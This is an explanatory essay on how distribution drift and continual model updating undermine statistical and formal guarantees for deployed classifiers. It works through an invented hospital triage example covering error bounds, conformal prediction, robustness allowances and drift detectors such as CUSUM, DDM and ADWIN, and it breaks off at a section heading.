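# Concept drift and continual learning in deployed systems: how guarantees lapse and when to fall back

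## What a guarantee for a deployed model says and what can change under it

A machine-learning model is trained on past data and then used on cases that arrive later. Drift is any change over time in the process that generates those cases. Concept drift, in the narrow sense, is a change in how outcomes depend on inputs. Continual learning means repeatedly updating a model on new data, often while it is in use. A guarantee is a statement about a system's behaviour that holds, often with a stated probability, if its assumptions hold. Drift and updating can both undermine a guarantee. A certificate records a guarantee's claim, confidence level and assumptions, and the model version and conditions the guarantee covers.

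Take an invented hospital that uses a classifier to sort arriving patients by urgency. Before switching it on, the hospital tests it on 2,000 past cases that played no part in training and whose labels (the true outcomes) it knows. The classifier gets 80 of them wrong, or 4%. Since 2,000 cases are only a sample, the true error rate may be higher, and Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963 on averages of independent bounded quantities, limits by how much. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, derives the form that suits a classifier. With probability at least 1 − δ,

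true error ≤ observed error + √( ln(1/δ) / 2m ),

where m is the number of test cases and δ is the risk of a wrong bound that the user accepts. With m = 2,000 and δ = 0.05 the added term is √(3.0/4,000), about 2.7 percentage points. The hospital gets a ceiling of 6.7% and certifies the error as below 7%.

Some months later, a new group of patients begins to arrive. They make up 20% of cases, and the classifier misclassifies 40% of them. Its error rate on everyone else is still 4%, so its overall error rate is now 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 40% = 11.2%.

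Nobody made a mistake in the arithmetic of the certificate. Written out in full, it is a conditional statement:

> If the hospital fixed the classifier before testing it, and the 2,000 test cases **and all future cases** are independent draws from one distribution, then, with probability at least 95% over the draw of the test cases, the error rate on future cases is below 7%.

The words in bold mark the assumption that failed. The certificate stopped applying because the new patients, on whom the error is 11.2%, come from a different population. To refute it, someone would have to show that the error on the original population was above 7% all along. In practice, this means that rerunning the original test would turn up nothing wrong, because the same classifier would again make 80 errors on the same 2,000 cases.

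### Three kinds of guarantee

The hospital's certificate is a held-out error bound. Langford treats each test case as the toss of a biased coin that comes up "error" with the true error rate, so the number of errors follows a binomial distribution. The bound is the largest true rate at which so few errors would still have probability δ. Hoeffding's formula is a convenient but loose approximation. For 80 errors in 2,000 cases, the exact calculation gives a ceiling of about 4.8%. More test cases tighten either version slowly. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that precision improves with the square root of the sample size, so halving the hospital's 2.7-point margin would take 8,000 cases. The cases must also be fresh. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) shows that the argument breaks on training data because the learner used those cases to pick the classifier, so its errors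 on them no longer average out to the true error. The hospital can make sure the classifier is fixed before testing. Langford calls independent draws from one distribution "the only unverifiable assumption" of his model, and extra test cases cannot compensate if that assumption fails.

A bound like this also covers an average over all patients, which can hide a badly served minority. Certifying each group separately solves this but can require far more data. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much for systems that answer only when they appear reliable enough. Suppose the certified limit is 10% errors, the true rate is 5%, and the operator wants an 80% chance that the test issues a certificate. One group then needs 179 answered test cases, while fifty groups need 450 each. If the true rate is 9%, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407. Even with that much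 data, a hospital could not certify a patient group that first appears after the test.

Conformal prediction offers a different kind of guarantee. The system returns a set of possible answers (for one patient, perhaps "immediate" and "urgent") that is guaranteed to contain the true answer at a chosen rate, say 90%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the common "split" version. The hospital keeps back some labelled cases for calibration, say 99, and gives each a score that is high when the true label is implausible under the model, such as minus the model's estimated probability of that label. It uses the 90th smallest score as a threshold. For a new patient, the set contains every urgency level that scores no higher than the threshold. The proof ranks the score of the new patient's true label together with the 99 calibration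 scores, making 100 in all. If nothing sets the new patient apart from the calibration cases, the new score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100 (leaving ties aside). It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and whenever it is, the set contains the true label.

The exact form of "nothing sets the new patient apart" is exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the cases stays the same when their order changes. This is weaker than independence, since cases drawn without replacement from a finite file are exchangeable but not independent. The argument also holds for any model, because the only effect of a bad one is large sets. But the 90% is an average over patients and over calibration samples, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) stresses, and not a guarantee for an individual patient. The new group breaks exchangeability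 because a model that misjudges these patients will tend to give their true labels high scores, so their ranks cluster near the top.

Electricity grid operators can use a low-compute model to decide which possible component failures they need not simulate in full. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) tested a conformal-type certificate meant to keep the violation rate among the skipped failures within 0.15. The certificate was valid on one standard test grid, but on two others the rate reached 0.5 to 0.86. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), which covers question-answering systems that look up documents, separates what is proved about such a certificate from what is assumed. It proves that the bound is exact for the calibration data at any sample size, but extending the bound to users' queries requires the assumption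 that later scores follow the same distribution as the calibration scores.

Checking whether a guarantee still holds starts with identifying the quantity it covers. A conformal set that contains the truth 90% of the time does not imply a 10% error rate among the cases a system chooses to answer. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested decision models built on language models under changed data, with a 10% limit on this error rate, and split-conformal sets exceeded the limit in a third to a half of the tests. Drift may explain some of these failures, and using a guarantee that covers a different quantity may explain others.

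In formal verification, an engineer writes a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings and proves that a property holds in every situation the model allows. For the triage classifier, the property might be that no patient with a recorded oxygen saturation below 85% ever gets "can wait", whatever the other inputs, as long as each is within its stated range. The proof doesn't rely on sampling, so it carries no 5% risk of an unlucky sample, but it does depend on a correct model of the environment. If the hospital buys monitors that report saturation as a fraction instead of a percentage, the theorem remains true of a model that no longer matches the ward. Some methods combine elements of formal verification and sampling. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (2025) computes a region that a system's states should stay inside, then counts how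 many freshly sampled runs leave it and applies the same binomial bound the hospital used. This result also depends on future runs coming from the same distribution as the sampled ones.

### Which part of the data changes

Let X stand for the inputs (age, symptoms, vital signs) and Y for the outcome. Their joint distribution splits into two factors,

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X),

that is, how common each kind of patient is, and how likely each outcome is for a patient of that kind. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, define drift between two times as any difference in the joint distribution, so a change in either factor is enough. A period in which the joint distribution stays put is a regime.

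Covariate shift is a change in P(X) alone. If a retirement village opens near the hospital, the average patient will be older, but an 80-year-old with chest pain will be as likely as before to need a doctor at once.

Label shift is a change in how often each outcome occurs. The survey *Active learning for data streams* (2023) uses influenza as its example, since the share of people who have it varies with the seasons and with outbreaks. In the usual version, patients with the disease look the same as before, but there are more of them. Suppose 80% of flu patients and 10% of other patients show a certain pattern of symptoms. The probability that a patient with the pattern has flu is 30% when flu accounts for 5% of arrivals, and 77% when it accounts for 30%. So P(Y | X) has changed too, even though flu causes the same symptoms as before. Webb and colleagues make the general point that P(Y)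 cannot change unless P(X) or P(Y | X) also changes.

Concept drift in the narrow sense is a change in P(Y | X) from any cause, usually a change in the world that gives the same inputs a different outcome. In an example from Webb and colleagues, a taxpayer with the same attributes may no longer count as compliant after a tax reform. In the hospital, a new virus strain could make a previously mild set of symptoms dangerous. The change may affect only part of the input space, as when a new kind of fraud appears while the old kinds continue unchanged.

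Papers on drift use terms inconsistently. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review, uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution, because a growing number of publications do. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) uses "distributional shift" as another name for a change in P(Y | X), though many people would take it to mean any kind of drift. "Prior probability shift" means a change in P(Y) in *Frouros* (2022), which describes a software library for detecting drift, but Webb and colleagues list it as a name for a change in P(Y | X). Anyone comparing two papers should check the formulas rather than rely on the names.

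Whether the hospital's new group is a case of covariate shift or concept drift depends on what the hospital records. If the inputs show who belongs to the group, and patients like them always had these outcomes, it is covariate shift. The classifier was always bad at such patients but used to see hardly any. If the inputs do not distinguish them from the old patients, it is concept drift, because the same recorded symptoms now go with different outcomes.

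The type of drift strongly affects what an operator can do next. Priye and colleagues tested a certified system that routes users' requests, with a target of 90% precision. When they raised the share of requests outside its scope to 30%, precision fell to 0.753. Reweighting the old calibration cases to match the new mix raised precision to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. They then changed the outcomes while keeping P(X), the distribution of inputs, the same. Weights based on the inputs can't correct for this kind of change, because the inputs look the same. Recalibrating with fresh labels restored precision to 0.913 under a mild version of the change, but roughly halved the share of requests answered. Under a version twice as severe, the recalibrated system answered no requests.

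### Speed, recurrence and harm

Sudden drift replaces one distribution with another all at once, as in a market crash, which Webb and colleagues contrast with the slow decline of a recession. "Gradual" drift has two meanings in the literature. In *CaDrift* (2026) and *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026), it means that the old and new distributions coexist for a while until the new one takes over. Webb and colleagues call that probabilistic drift and reserve "gradual" for change that stays small over any short interval.

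The hospital's new group could easily arrive the first way, with its share rising gradually from nothing to 20%. The overall error is 5.8% when the share is 5% and 7.6% when it is 10%, and it passes 7% at a share of about 8.3%. The certificate could be said to lapse either when the mix starts to change, because its assumption fails then, or later, when the error passes 7% and the certified figure becomes false.

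Recurring drift brings back an earlier distribution, such as a hospital's winter patient mix. In principle, an old certificate could then apply again if the hospital has kept the model version it covers. But Webb and colleagues define recurrence as a distance of exactly zero between the earlier and later distributions, and the patient mix is seldom exactly the same from one winter to the next. They also note that seasons can start at different times and vary in length from year to year, so the calendar is an unreliable guide to when the earlier distribution has returned.

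Drift is harmful only if it raises the error, or some other chosen loss, beyond a stated tolerance, which for the hospital is 7%. If the classifier had made errors on only 2% of the new group, the overall error rate would have fallen to 3.6%. Concept drift can be benign too. Webb and colleagues describe two equally common products, each defective 10% of the time, until the maker halves the defect rate of one. The error of a classifier that always predicts "no defect" then drops from 10% to 7.5%. They also report a disagreement over whether P(Y | X) or P(X) matters more. One earlier paper favored P(Y | X), because a change there forces an update if the model is to stay accurate. The hospital example supports another paper's reply that a change in P(X) can make a rare kind of case common, and with it the model's mistakes on that kind.

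Even when drift is benign, the old test no longer supports the certificate. If the error rate on the new patients were 2%, the 7% figure would still be true, but the hospital could not know this from its old test, because the results would be the same if the rate were 40%.

### When the model changes too

So far the classifier has stood still. Continual learning adds a second moving part. Write f_t for the version of the model in use at time t and P_t for the distribution of cases at that time. The error that patients are exposed to is then

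error at time t = P_t( f_t(X) ≠ Y ),

and the hospital's certificate covers f_0 on P_0. Drift changes P_t. An update changes f_t, and the certificate lapses even if the patients are the same as ever, because the 80 errors in 2,000 belonged to another model. The new version may do better on the new group and worse on the old patients (the problem of forgetting). If the hospital added the 2,000 test cases to the training data, it cannot use them to find out, since the updated classifier is no longer independent of them.

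There are still good reasons to update a model. In *Towards Computational Performance Engineering for Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection*, Werner, Kumar and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on the first 5,000 records of a forest-cover dataset and fed it the rest as a stream. Of the four set-ups they compared, the one that never retrained had the lowest accuracy. Retraining after every 5,000 records was much more accurate, but it needed a label for every record. This was a small demonstration on one dataset, in a paper mainly about computational performance.

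When both parts are changing, it is hard to say what a certificate would cover. A natural candidate is the difference in error between the new version and the old one, which an operator would like to bound before releasing an update. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) develops a test for this but acknowledges that the difference has no fixed value under drift. The test can still support a claim about the average difference over the audit period. To learn about the present regime, an operator has to restart the test on a window of recent cases, which gives a somewhat looser bound.

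## How wrong a guarantee can become after a change in the data

When a certificate lapses, the certified figure should still be nearly right if the new regime resembles the old one, and a short argument gives an upper bound on the error.

### The total variation bound

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

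TV(P, Q) = max over all events A of | P(A) − Q(A) |.

The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old distribution P and the new distribution Q assign to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no cases in common. An event with probability p under P therefore has probability at least p − TV(P, Q) under Q.

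The hospital's new distribution is Q = 0.8 P + 0.2 N, where N describes the new group. For any event A,

P(A) − Q(A) = 0.2 × (P(A) − N(A)),

and since two probabilities differ by at most 1, the distance is at most 0.2. Suppose the hospital uses conformal prediction sets that contain the true urgency level for 90% of the old patients. After the change they contain it for at least 70% of all patients. By the same argument, the 7% ceiling on the classifier's error becomes 27%.

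The actual error is 11.2%, far below 27%. The bound is loose because it uses only the number of new patients, so it must hold even if the classifier is wrong about all of them. The hospital can tighten it slightly because four fifths of arrivals still come from the old population, where coverage is 90%, so overall coverage is at least 0.8 × 90% = 72%. Coverage could fall to 70% only if the sets had covered every patient who disappeared, but here the new group replaced a cross-section of the old population.

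*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) states this argument as a theorem. A second version is for an operator who has one calibration set and wants to be confident that the bound holds for that set. With c calibration cases and a risk δ that the bound is wrong, this version subtracts a further √(ln(2/δ)/(2c)). For 99 cases and δ = 0.05, the subtraction is 13.6 percentage points, which lowers the hospital's guarantee to about 56%.

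Subtracting a fixed amount does the most damage to guarantees about rare events. A loss of 20 percentage points lowers 90% coverage to 70%, which might still be useful, but it raises a failure rate of 0.1% to 20.1%.

### When every case comes from a slightly different distribution

So far there has been one clean change, with all the calibration cases on one side of it. In a slowly drifting stream, no two cases need come from the same distribution. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give a bound for this situation. Write Z for the whole sequence of n calibration cases followed by the new case, and Zⁱ for the same sequence after the new case and case i have swapped places. The operator gives each old case a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen without looking at the data, and takes a weighted quantile of the scores as the threshold. The coverage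 gap is the shortfall from the target, and

coverage gap ≤ Σ wᵢ × TV(Z, Zⁱ) / (1 + Σ wᵢ).

Each distance in the sum measures how much one such swap changes the joint distribution. If the data are exchangeable, all the distances are zero and the weights do not lower the guaranteed coverage. A tighter version of the bound depends only on how each swap changes the scores, so drift in inputs that have no effect on the scores does not lower the guaranteed coverage either.

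For independent cases, if an old case's distribution is at distance d from the new one's, the swap distance is at most 2d − d². This is roughly double d because a swap changes two places in the sequence. In the hospital example, d is 0.2, so the swap distance is at most 0.36, and with 99 equally weighted cases the bound allows a gap of 35.6 points. The simple argument gave a limit of 20 points, so the more general bound is looser for a single sharp change.

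The bound based on swapping two cases is much better when small differences run through the whole sequence. Barber and colleagues give the example of a yes/no outcome whose probability alternates between 0.5 − ε and 0.5 + ε. Over a long record this pattern becomes easy to detect, so the sequence as a whole is at a distance of almost 1 from any exchangeable one, and the simple argument gives no useful bound. But swapping two cases makes little difference, so the loss of coverage is at most 4ε, or 4 percentage points if ε is 0.01.

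Weights help when recent cases resemble the new one more than old cases do. Barber and colleagues consider weights that shrink by a constant factor r with each step into the past. If the distribution moves by at most ε per case, the gap is at most 2ε/(1 − r). If it jumped k cases ago and has been stable since, the gap is at most rᵏ. With r = 0.99, a drift of at most 0.0001 per case gives a gap of at most 2 percentage points. After a jump, the bound is 37 points after 100 new cases and 5 points after 300.

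With a smaller r, the method forgets old cases faster but has less data to work with. At r = 0.9, the same drift would lower coverage by at most 0.2 points, but the weights of all the old cases would add up to less than 9, however long the record is. The method gives the new case a weight of 1 and treats its unknown score as infinite. More than a tenth of the total weight is therefore on an infinite score, which makes the threshold for 90% coverage infinite too. The guarantee still holds, but it is useless because every prediction set contains every possible answer.

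Barber and colleagues tested the weights on 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states from the late 1990s. Ordinary conformal intervals with a 90% target covered 85.2% of the true values, with a long stretch of low coverage in the middle, when the transfers were noisier. Weights with r = 0.99 raised coverage to 89.0% and made the intervals about 7% wider. When the forecasting model also gave more weight to recent data, coverage was 89.3% and the intervals were narrower than the ordinary ones. After the researchers shuffled the records, all three methods came close to 90%, which is good evidence that drift had caused the loss of coverage. But each true value in this test was available before the next prediction, whereas a hospital that learns outcomes weeks later has no recent labelled cases to weight more heavily.

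Barber and colleagues point out that a rough idea of how the data drift is enough to choose sensible weights. But to certify a coverage figure, the hospital also needs a value for ε, which the method doesn't supply.

### A bound with a term nobody can measure

One might hope to estimate the distance between regimes from data. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, note that no finite sample gives an accurate estimate of total variation for arbitrary distributions, and that it is too strict a measure anyway, because it counts differences that no classifier of the kind in use could be affected by. They replace it with a distance tied to a class H of models, such as all linear rules. For yes/no classification, every model h in the class satisfies

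new error of h ≤ old error of h + D + λ.

The old error is what the hospital's original test measured. D is a distance between the old and new inputs. Any two models in H disagree on some fraction of the old inputs and some fraction of the new ones, and D is the largest difference between those fractions over all pairs of models. The last term, λ, is the sum of the old and new errors of h*, the model in H for which that sum is smallest.

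The proof takes three steps. In the new regime, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on new inputs exceeds the rate on old inputs by at most D. On old inputs, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. The error of h in the new regime is therefore at most its old error, plus D, plus the errors of h* in both regimes.

Estimating D requires no labels, but it can require very large samples of inputs from both regimes. Ben-David and colleagues add a margin for sampling error that depends on the model class's VC dimension, the largest number of points that its models can label in every possible way. A linear rule on nine inputs has VC dimension 10. With 2,000 patients from each regime and a 5% chance that the bound fails, the margin is 1.16, which is already more than the maximum possible error rate of 1. Reducing the margin to 0.05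 would take about two million patients from each regime. The bound is therefore impractical as a numerical guarantee for a hospital, but it shows what a guarantee across regimes depends on.

Collecting more inputs would not help estimate λ. Suppose 30% of patients show a mild-looking pattern of symptoms, and a new virus strain makes every one of these cases urgent when none was before. The recorded symptoms are as common as before, so D is zero. But any answer a model gives for this pattern is wrong in one of the two regimes, so λ is at least 0.3. If the strain never arrived, λ could be a few percent, and the hospital's unlabelled records would look exactly the same. No calculation on those records can distinguish the two situations, because λ includes an error rate in the new regime, which can only be measured with new outcomes.

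Ben-David and colleagues assume that λ is small, which is often reasonable. In their example, a spam filter is moved from one group of users to another, and the two groups mostly agree on what spam is. If λ is large, no model in the class does well in both regimes, and training on old data is unlikely to produce a good one for the new regime. But an operator with enough new labels to estimate λ can also test the deployed classifier directly. With 2,000 new labels, the hospital could repeat its original test and get a ceiling within 2.7 points of the observed error, without D or λ.

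### Guarantees with an allowance for change

An operator can choose in advance the largest shift in the data to protect against and ask for a guarantee that holds for every distribution within that limit, instead of working out afterwards how wrong a guarantee has become.

One such limit is a bound on the density ratio, which is how many times as common a kind of case is in the new regime as in the old. If no kind of case becomes more than B times as common, no failure rate can grow by more than a factor of B. Barber and colleagues prove a result of this form. The bound is useful when a group leaves. Suppose the new group had made up 20% of patients when the hospital calibrated its sets, and the group then went elsewhere. Everyone else's share grows from 80% to 100%, so B is 1.25 and a 10% miss rate can rise to at most 12.5%. The bound is much looser when a group arrives. If the group's share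 grows from 1% to 20%, B is 20 and the ceiling on the miss rate is 200%. If the group is entirely new, B is infinite and the bound gives no ceiling.

Density ratios can also be used to correct a guarantee. Weighted conformal prediction weights each calibration case by its ratio, which restores average coverage under covariate shift if the operator knows the ratios. When some ratios are large, however, a few old cases can receive most of the total weight. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example with a ratio of about 21 in one small group and 0.99 elsewhere, which fits a group growing from about one case in 2,000 to one in 100. The total variation distance is only about 0.01, yet any bound scaled by the largest ratio is as loose as if the calibration sample were 21 times smaller. The paper derives a better bound from the average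 squared deviation of the ratio from 1 and the average ratio in the part of the new population where it is highest. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) caps the weights, which makes unbounded ratios manageable but introduces a bias. None of these methods helps with patients unlike any in the old data. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sepsis predictor used on a much older population than it was trained on, and treats such a shift as grounds for an alarm and retraining because reweighting cannot easily correct for it.

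The other common limit is a ball, meaning all distributions within a given radius of the old one. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, work out the worst case over such a ball for conformal sets. In one version the radius ρ limits half the average squared deviation of the density ratio from 1. An event with probability β under the old distribution then keeps a probability of at least

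g(β) = β − √(2ρβ(1 − β)),

or zero if this is negative. For an ordinary 90% set, g(0.9) is the lowest coverage possible anywhere in the ball. To keep 90% throughout the ball, the operator solves g(β) = 0.9 and calibrates at that higher level β.

| Allowed change ρ | Lowest coverage of an ordinary 90% set | Level needed to keep 90% | Threshold with 99 calibration scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90th smallest |
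| 0.02 | 84% | 94.5% | 95th smallest |
| 0.1 | 77% | 97.3% | 98th smallest |
| 0.5 | 60% | 99.2% | none: the set contains every answer |
| 4.5 | 0% | 99.9% | none: the set contains every answer |

If nothing else changes, a group that grows from 10% to 20% of arrivals gives a ρ of about 0.06, and one that grows from 1% to 20% gives about 1.8. To tolerate the larger change, the hospital would need nearly 400 calibration cases, and even then its threshold would be the largest calibration score. With 99 cases, the hospital has no useful guarantee once ρ exceeds about 0.41.

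If the true change is larger than the allowance, coverage falls gradually. A hospital that allows for a change of 0.02 but faces a change of 0.1 still gets at least 85% coverage, compared with 77% if it had made no allowance.

The limit is reached sooner with total variation. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025), which predicts during operation whether a system will satisfy a formal specification, gives the worst case for this distance as β minus the allowance. The hospital needs an allowance of 0.2, so a 90% guarantee would require calibration at 110%, which is impossible, and only a set containing every possible answer would meet the guarantee.

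The sets are larger partly because they protect against changes that nobody expects. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) criticises the single ball for combining changes in the inputs with changes in how outcomes depend on them, and treats the two separately so that the sets can be smaller. This makes sense for the hospital, which can see how its inputs have changed without waiting for labels, but it would still have to guess how far P(Y | X) has moved.

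The certificate is only as good as the chosen allowance, ρ. An allowance of zero is hard to defend, because Cauchois and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers built new test sets for two standard image-recognition benchmarks, following the original procedures, and found error rates 50% to 100% higher than the published ones. To choose ρ, they search the calibration data for the subgroups on which the prediction sets do worst, ignoring very small ones, and make ρ large enough to protect them. The sets should then remain reliable if future data contain a different mix of the same subgroups. Cauchois and colleagues call the method "well-motivated, but still heuristic". It would not have found the hospital's new group, because that group was not in the calibration data.

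*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) calibrates the radius by conformal prediction and proves that, at a chosen rate, the ball contains the distribution met in use. But the proof assumes that the calibration samples and the new one are exchangeable, so it covers only disturbances like those in the calibration data. This can still be progress, because a hospital with records of many past changes at similar hospitals might find it easier to argue that the next change will resemble those than that the next patient will resemble the old patients. It would have to make that argument on medical grounds, since the proof assumes the resemblance.

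### Proofs about a model of the world

Formal proofs depend on a world model in the same way that the earlier guarantees depend on the old distribution. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that safety-critical AI systems should carry quantitative guarantees built from three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that establishes that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The paper argues that testing alone can't give strong enough assurance, since developers should assume that the distribution will shift, not least because powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations.

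A world model can cover situations that no test sampled, which is an advantage over the hospital's 2,000 cases, but the model itself may contain errors. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if it is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system proved safe relative to it is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, this lower bound is 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. Keeping it at 99% over 1,000 steps requires an ε of about one in 100,000. The calculation counts every modelling error as an accident, so the true probability of safety may be much higher. But the guarantee depends on ε, as the guarantee for the conformal sets depended on ρ, and the proof can't supply ε.

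World models can include an allowance too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that where people are too complex to model accurately, the model should list a set of possible behaviours and the verifier should check every one. The hospital could do this with its rule that no patient with an oxygen saturation below 85% gets "can wait". If its sensors may read up to 3 points too high, the classifier must never answer "can wait" for a recorded value below 88%. An allowance of 15 points would rule out that answer for every reading below 100%, so the classifier would have to mark almost every patient urgent to meet the guarantee.

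One objection is that the world is too complicated for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least puts them in writing, where a regulator can challenge them. I can't rebut that as an argument for making assumptions explicit.

They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then accurate world models are possible. This second argument is weaker because it suggests that an accurate model could exist, but not that the engineers who wrote the certificate have one, or that it will stay accurate.

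Writing assumptions down also lets a system check some of them while it runs. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring for signs that the world model is wrong, with a trustworthy backup system ready to take over. If the hospital's model includes the assumption that saturation arrives as a percentage between 50 and 100, and new monitors send fractions, the first reading of 0.93 violates it, and the hospital can detect this without labels. But a monitor that reads 5 points too high, when the proof allows for 3, would pass the same check, because each reading is plausible on its own.

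## Detecting harmful drift when true outcomes are known

Suppose the hospital eventually learns how urgent every case really was. It can then keep a running record, with a one for each patient the classifier got wrong and a zero for each it got right. It needs a rule for deciding when the ones have become too frequent. Statisticians developed such rules for factory inspection long before anyone applied them to classifiers.

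### The classical detectors

E. S. Page published the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, in 1954. It accumulates excess error. Let eₜ be 1 if the classifier gets case t wrong and 0 otherwise. The hospital chooses a reference rate k and a threshold h, starts from S₀ = 0 and computes

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − k),

with an alarm as soon as Sₜ reaches h.

With k = 0.07, the certified ceiling, each error adds 0.93 and each correct answer subtracts 0.07. If the classifier gets the first patient right, the sum stays at 0. An error on the second lifts it to 0.93. Five correct answers bring it down to 0.58, another error raises it to 1.51, a correct answer lowers it to 1.44, and a third error takes it to 2.37. At the old error rate of 4%, the sum loses 0.03 per case on average and keeps falling back to zero. At 11.2% it gains 0.042 per case, so with h = 10 the alarm comes after about 10/0.042 = 238 cases.

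The Page-Hinkley test is similar but usually replaces the fixed k with the average error so far plus a tolerance. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) gives its expected time to alarm as roughly the threshold divided by the difference between the jump in the error rate and the tolerance. For a jump of 7.2 points and a tolerance of 3 points, this is the same 238 cases.

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and a longer wait. If the error rate is p and has not changed, the average number of cases before a false alarm is at least e^(θh), where θ is the positive solution of

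p e^(θ(1−k)) + (1 − p) e^(−θk) = 1.

For p = 4% this gives at least 58,000 cases between false alarms. But the hospital does not know that p is 4%, because its test of 2,000 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.8%. At that rate, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 2,000 cases.

*Learning with Drift Detection* (Gama, Medas and colleagues, 2004) introduced the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which monitors the error rate directly. After i cases with error rate pᵢ, it computes the standard deviation sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i) and stores the values p_min and s_min from when pᵢ + sᵢ was lowest. It issues a warning when pᵢ + sᵢ reaches p_min + 2s_min and declares drift at p_min + 3s_min. The system then trains a new model on the cases that have arrived since the warning.

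Gama and colleagues tested DDM on artificial data streams. In one, the correct classification suddenly reversed, and a neural network that kept learning from all the data ended with an error rate of 48.9%, compared with 1.9% when it used DDM. They also used 45,312 half-hourly records from an Australian electricity market. A decision tree trained on the whole history had an error rate of 18.7% on the last day, compared with 10.4% for one trained on the stretch that DDM selected. The researchers found no stretch that did better, even when they used the test answers to choose it.

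DDM never raised an alarm on a census dataset with no expected drift, which Gama and colleagues took as a sign of robustness. One dataset is weak evidence, though. *What Changed?* (2026), a later benchmark, tried to tune several detectors to give no false alarms on stable streams, but DDM gave some at every setting. Page-Hinkley gave none when its threshold was high enough, but at that threshold it missed every change in SEA, a standard artificial stream.

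Bifet and Gavaldà's ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent cases and tries different ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the two parts' error rates differ by more than a Hoeffding-type margin, it declares drift and drops the older part. The user does not have to guess in advance how fast the data will change, and Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) prove limits on ADWIN's false positives and false negatives in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*. These guarantees require a cautious margin, and ADWIN missed 60% of the SEA changes in the benchmark of *What Changed?*.

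An alarm from any of these detectors means that errors have become more frequent, but it doesn't show why. In the same benchmark, the detectors also raised alarms on a stream where only the inputs had changed, so an operator who took every alarm as proof of concept drift could retrain for the wrong reason.

### Why testing every day inflates false alarms

The hospital could instead run an ordinary significance test each evening, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when the error rate is exactly 7%. If each test uses only that day's patients, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. If each test uses all the cases so far, the risk grows more slowly because successive tests share most of their data, but it still approaches 100% over time. The 5% applies to one test at a sample size fixed beforehand, and a monitor that stops at the first bad result has no fixed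 sample size.

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) demonstrate the effect with simulated yes/no data whose true mean never changes. They compute a standard lower confidence bound with a 10% error rate. When they check the bound once per sequence, it exceeds the true mean about 10% of the time, as it should. When they recompute it as data arrive, the share of sequences in which it has ever exceeded the true mean soon passes 10%.

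One can fix this by dividing the 5% among all future tests, for example in proportion to 1/i² for the i-th test. The total risk then stays within 5%, but the test on day 365 must use a significance level of about one in 4.4 million. This correction is stricter than necessary because it counts each evening's test as a new chance of error, even though the test shares nearly all of its data with the previous one.

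### Bets that stay valid at every look

The better fix is an anytime-valid bound, whose error probability holds however often the hospital checks the results and whenever it stops. Such a bound can be built from an imaginary bet. The hospital starts with a stake of 1 and, before each case, bets that the classifier will err, at odds that would be fair if the error rate were 7%. At one bet size, an error multiplies the stake by 1.6 and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.955. The average multiplier is 0.07 × 1.6 + 0.93 × 0.955 = 1, so at an error rate of 7% or lower the stake does not grow on average.

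Ville's inequality guarantees that the stake in such a fair or unfavourable game has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. If its stake reaches 20, the hospital can reject "the error rate is at most 7%" with a 5% risk of being wrong, no matter when this happens or how often it has checked. At the new error rate of 11.2%, the logarithm of the stake grows by 0.0116 per case on average, so a bet that starts at the change reaches 20 after about 258 cases. This bet size is the best one for an error rate of 11.2%, which the hospital would not know, so practical methods adjust the bet using past cases.

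The hospital bets against every possible error rate at once, and the smallest rate it has not yet rejected is a lower bound on the true rate.

### The sequential risk monitor

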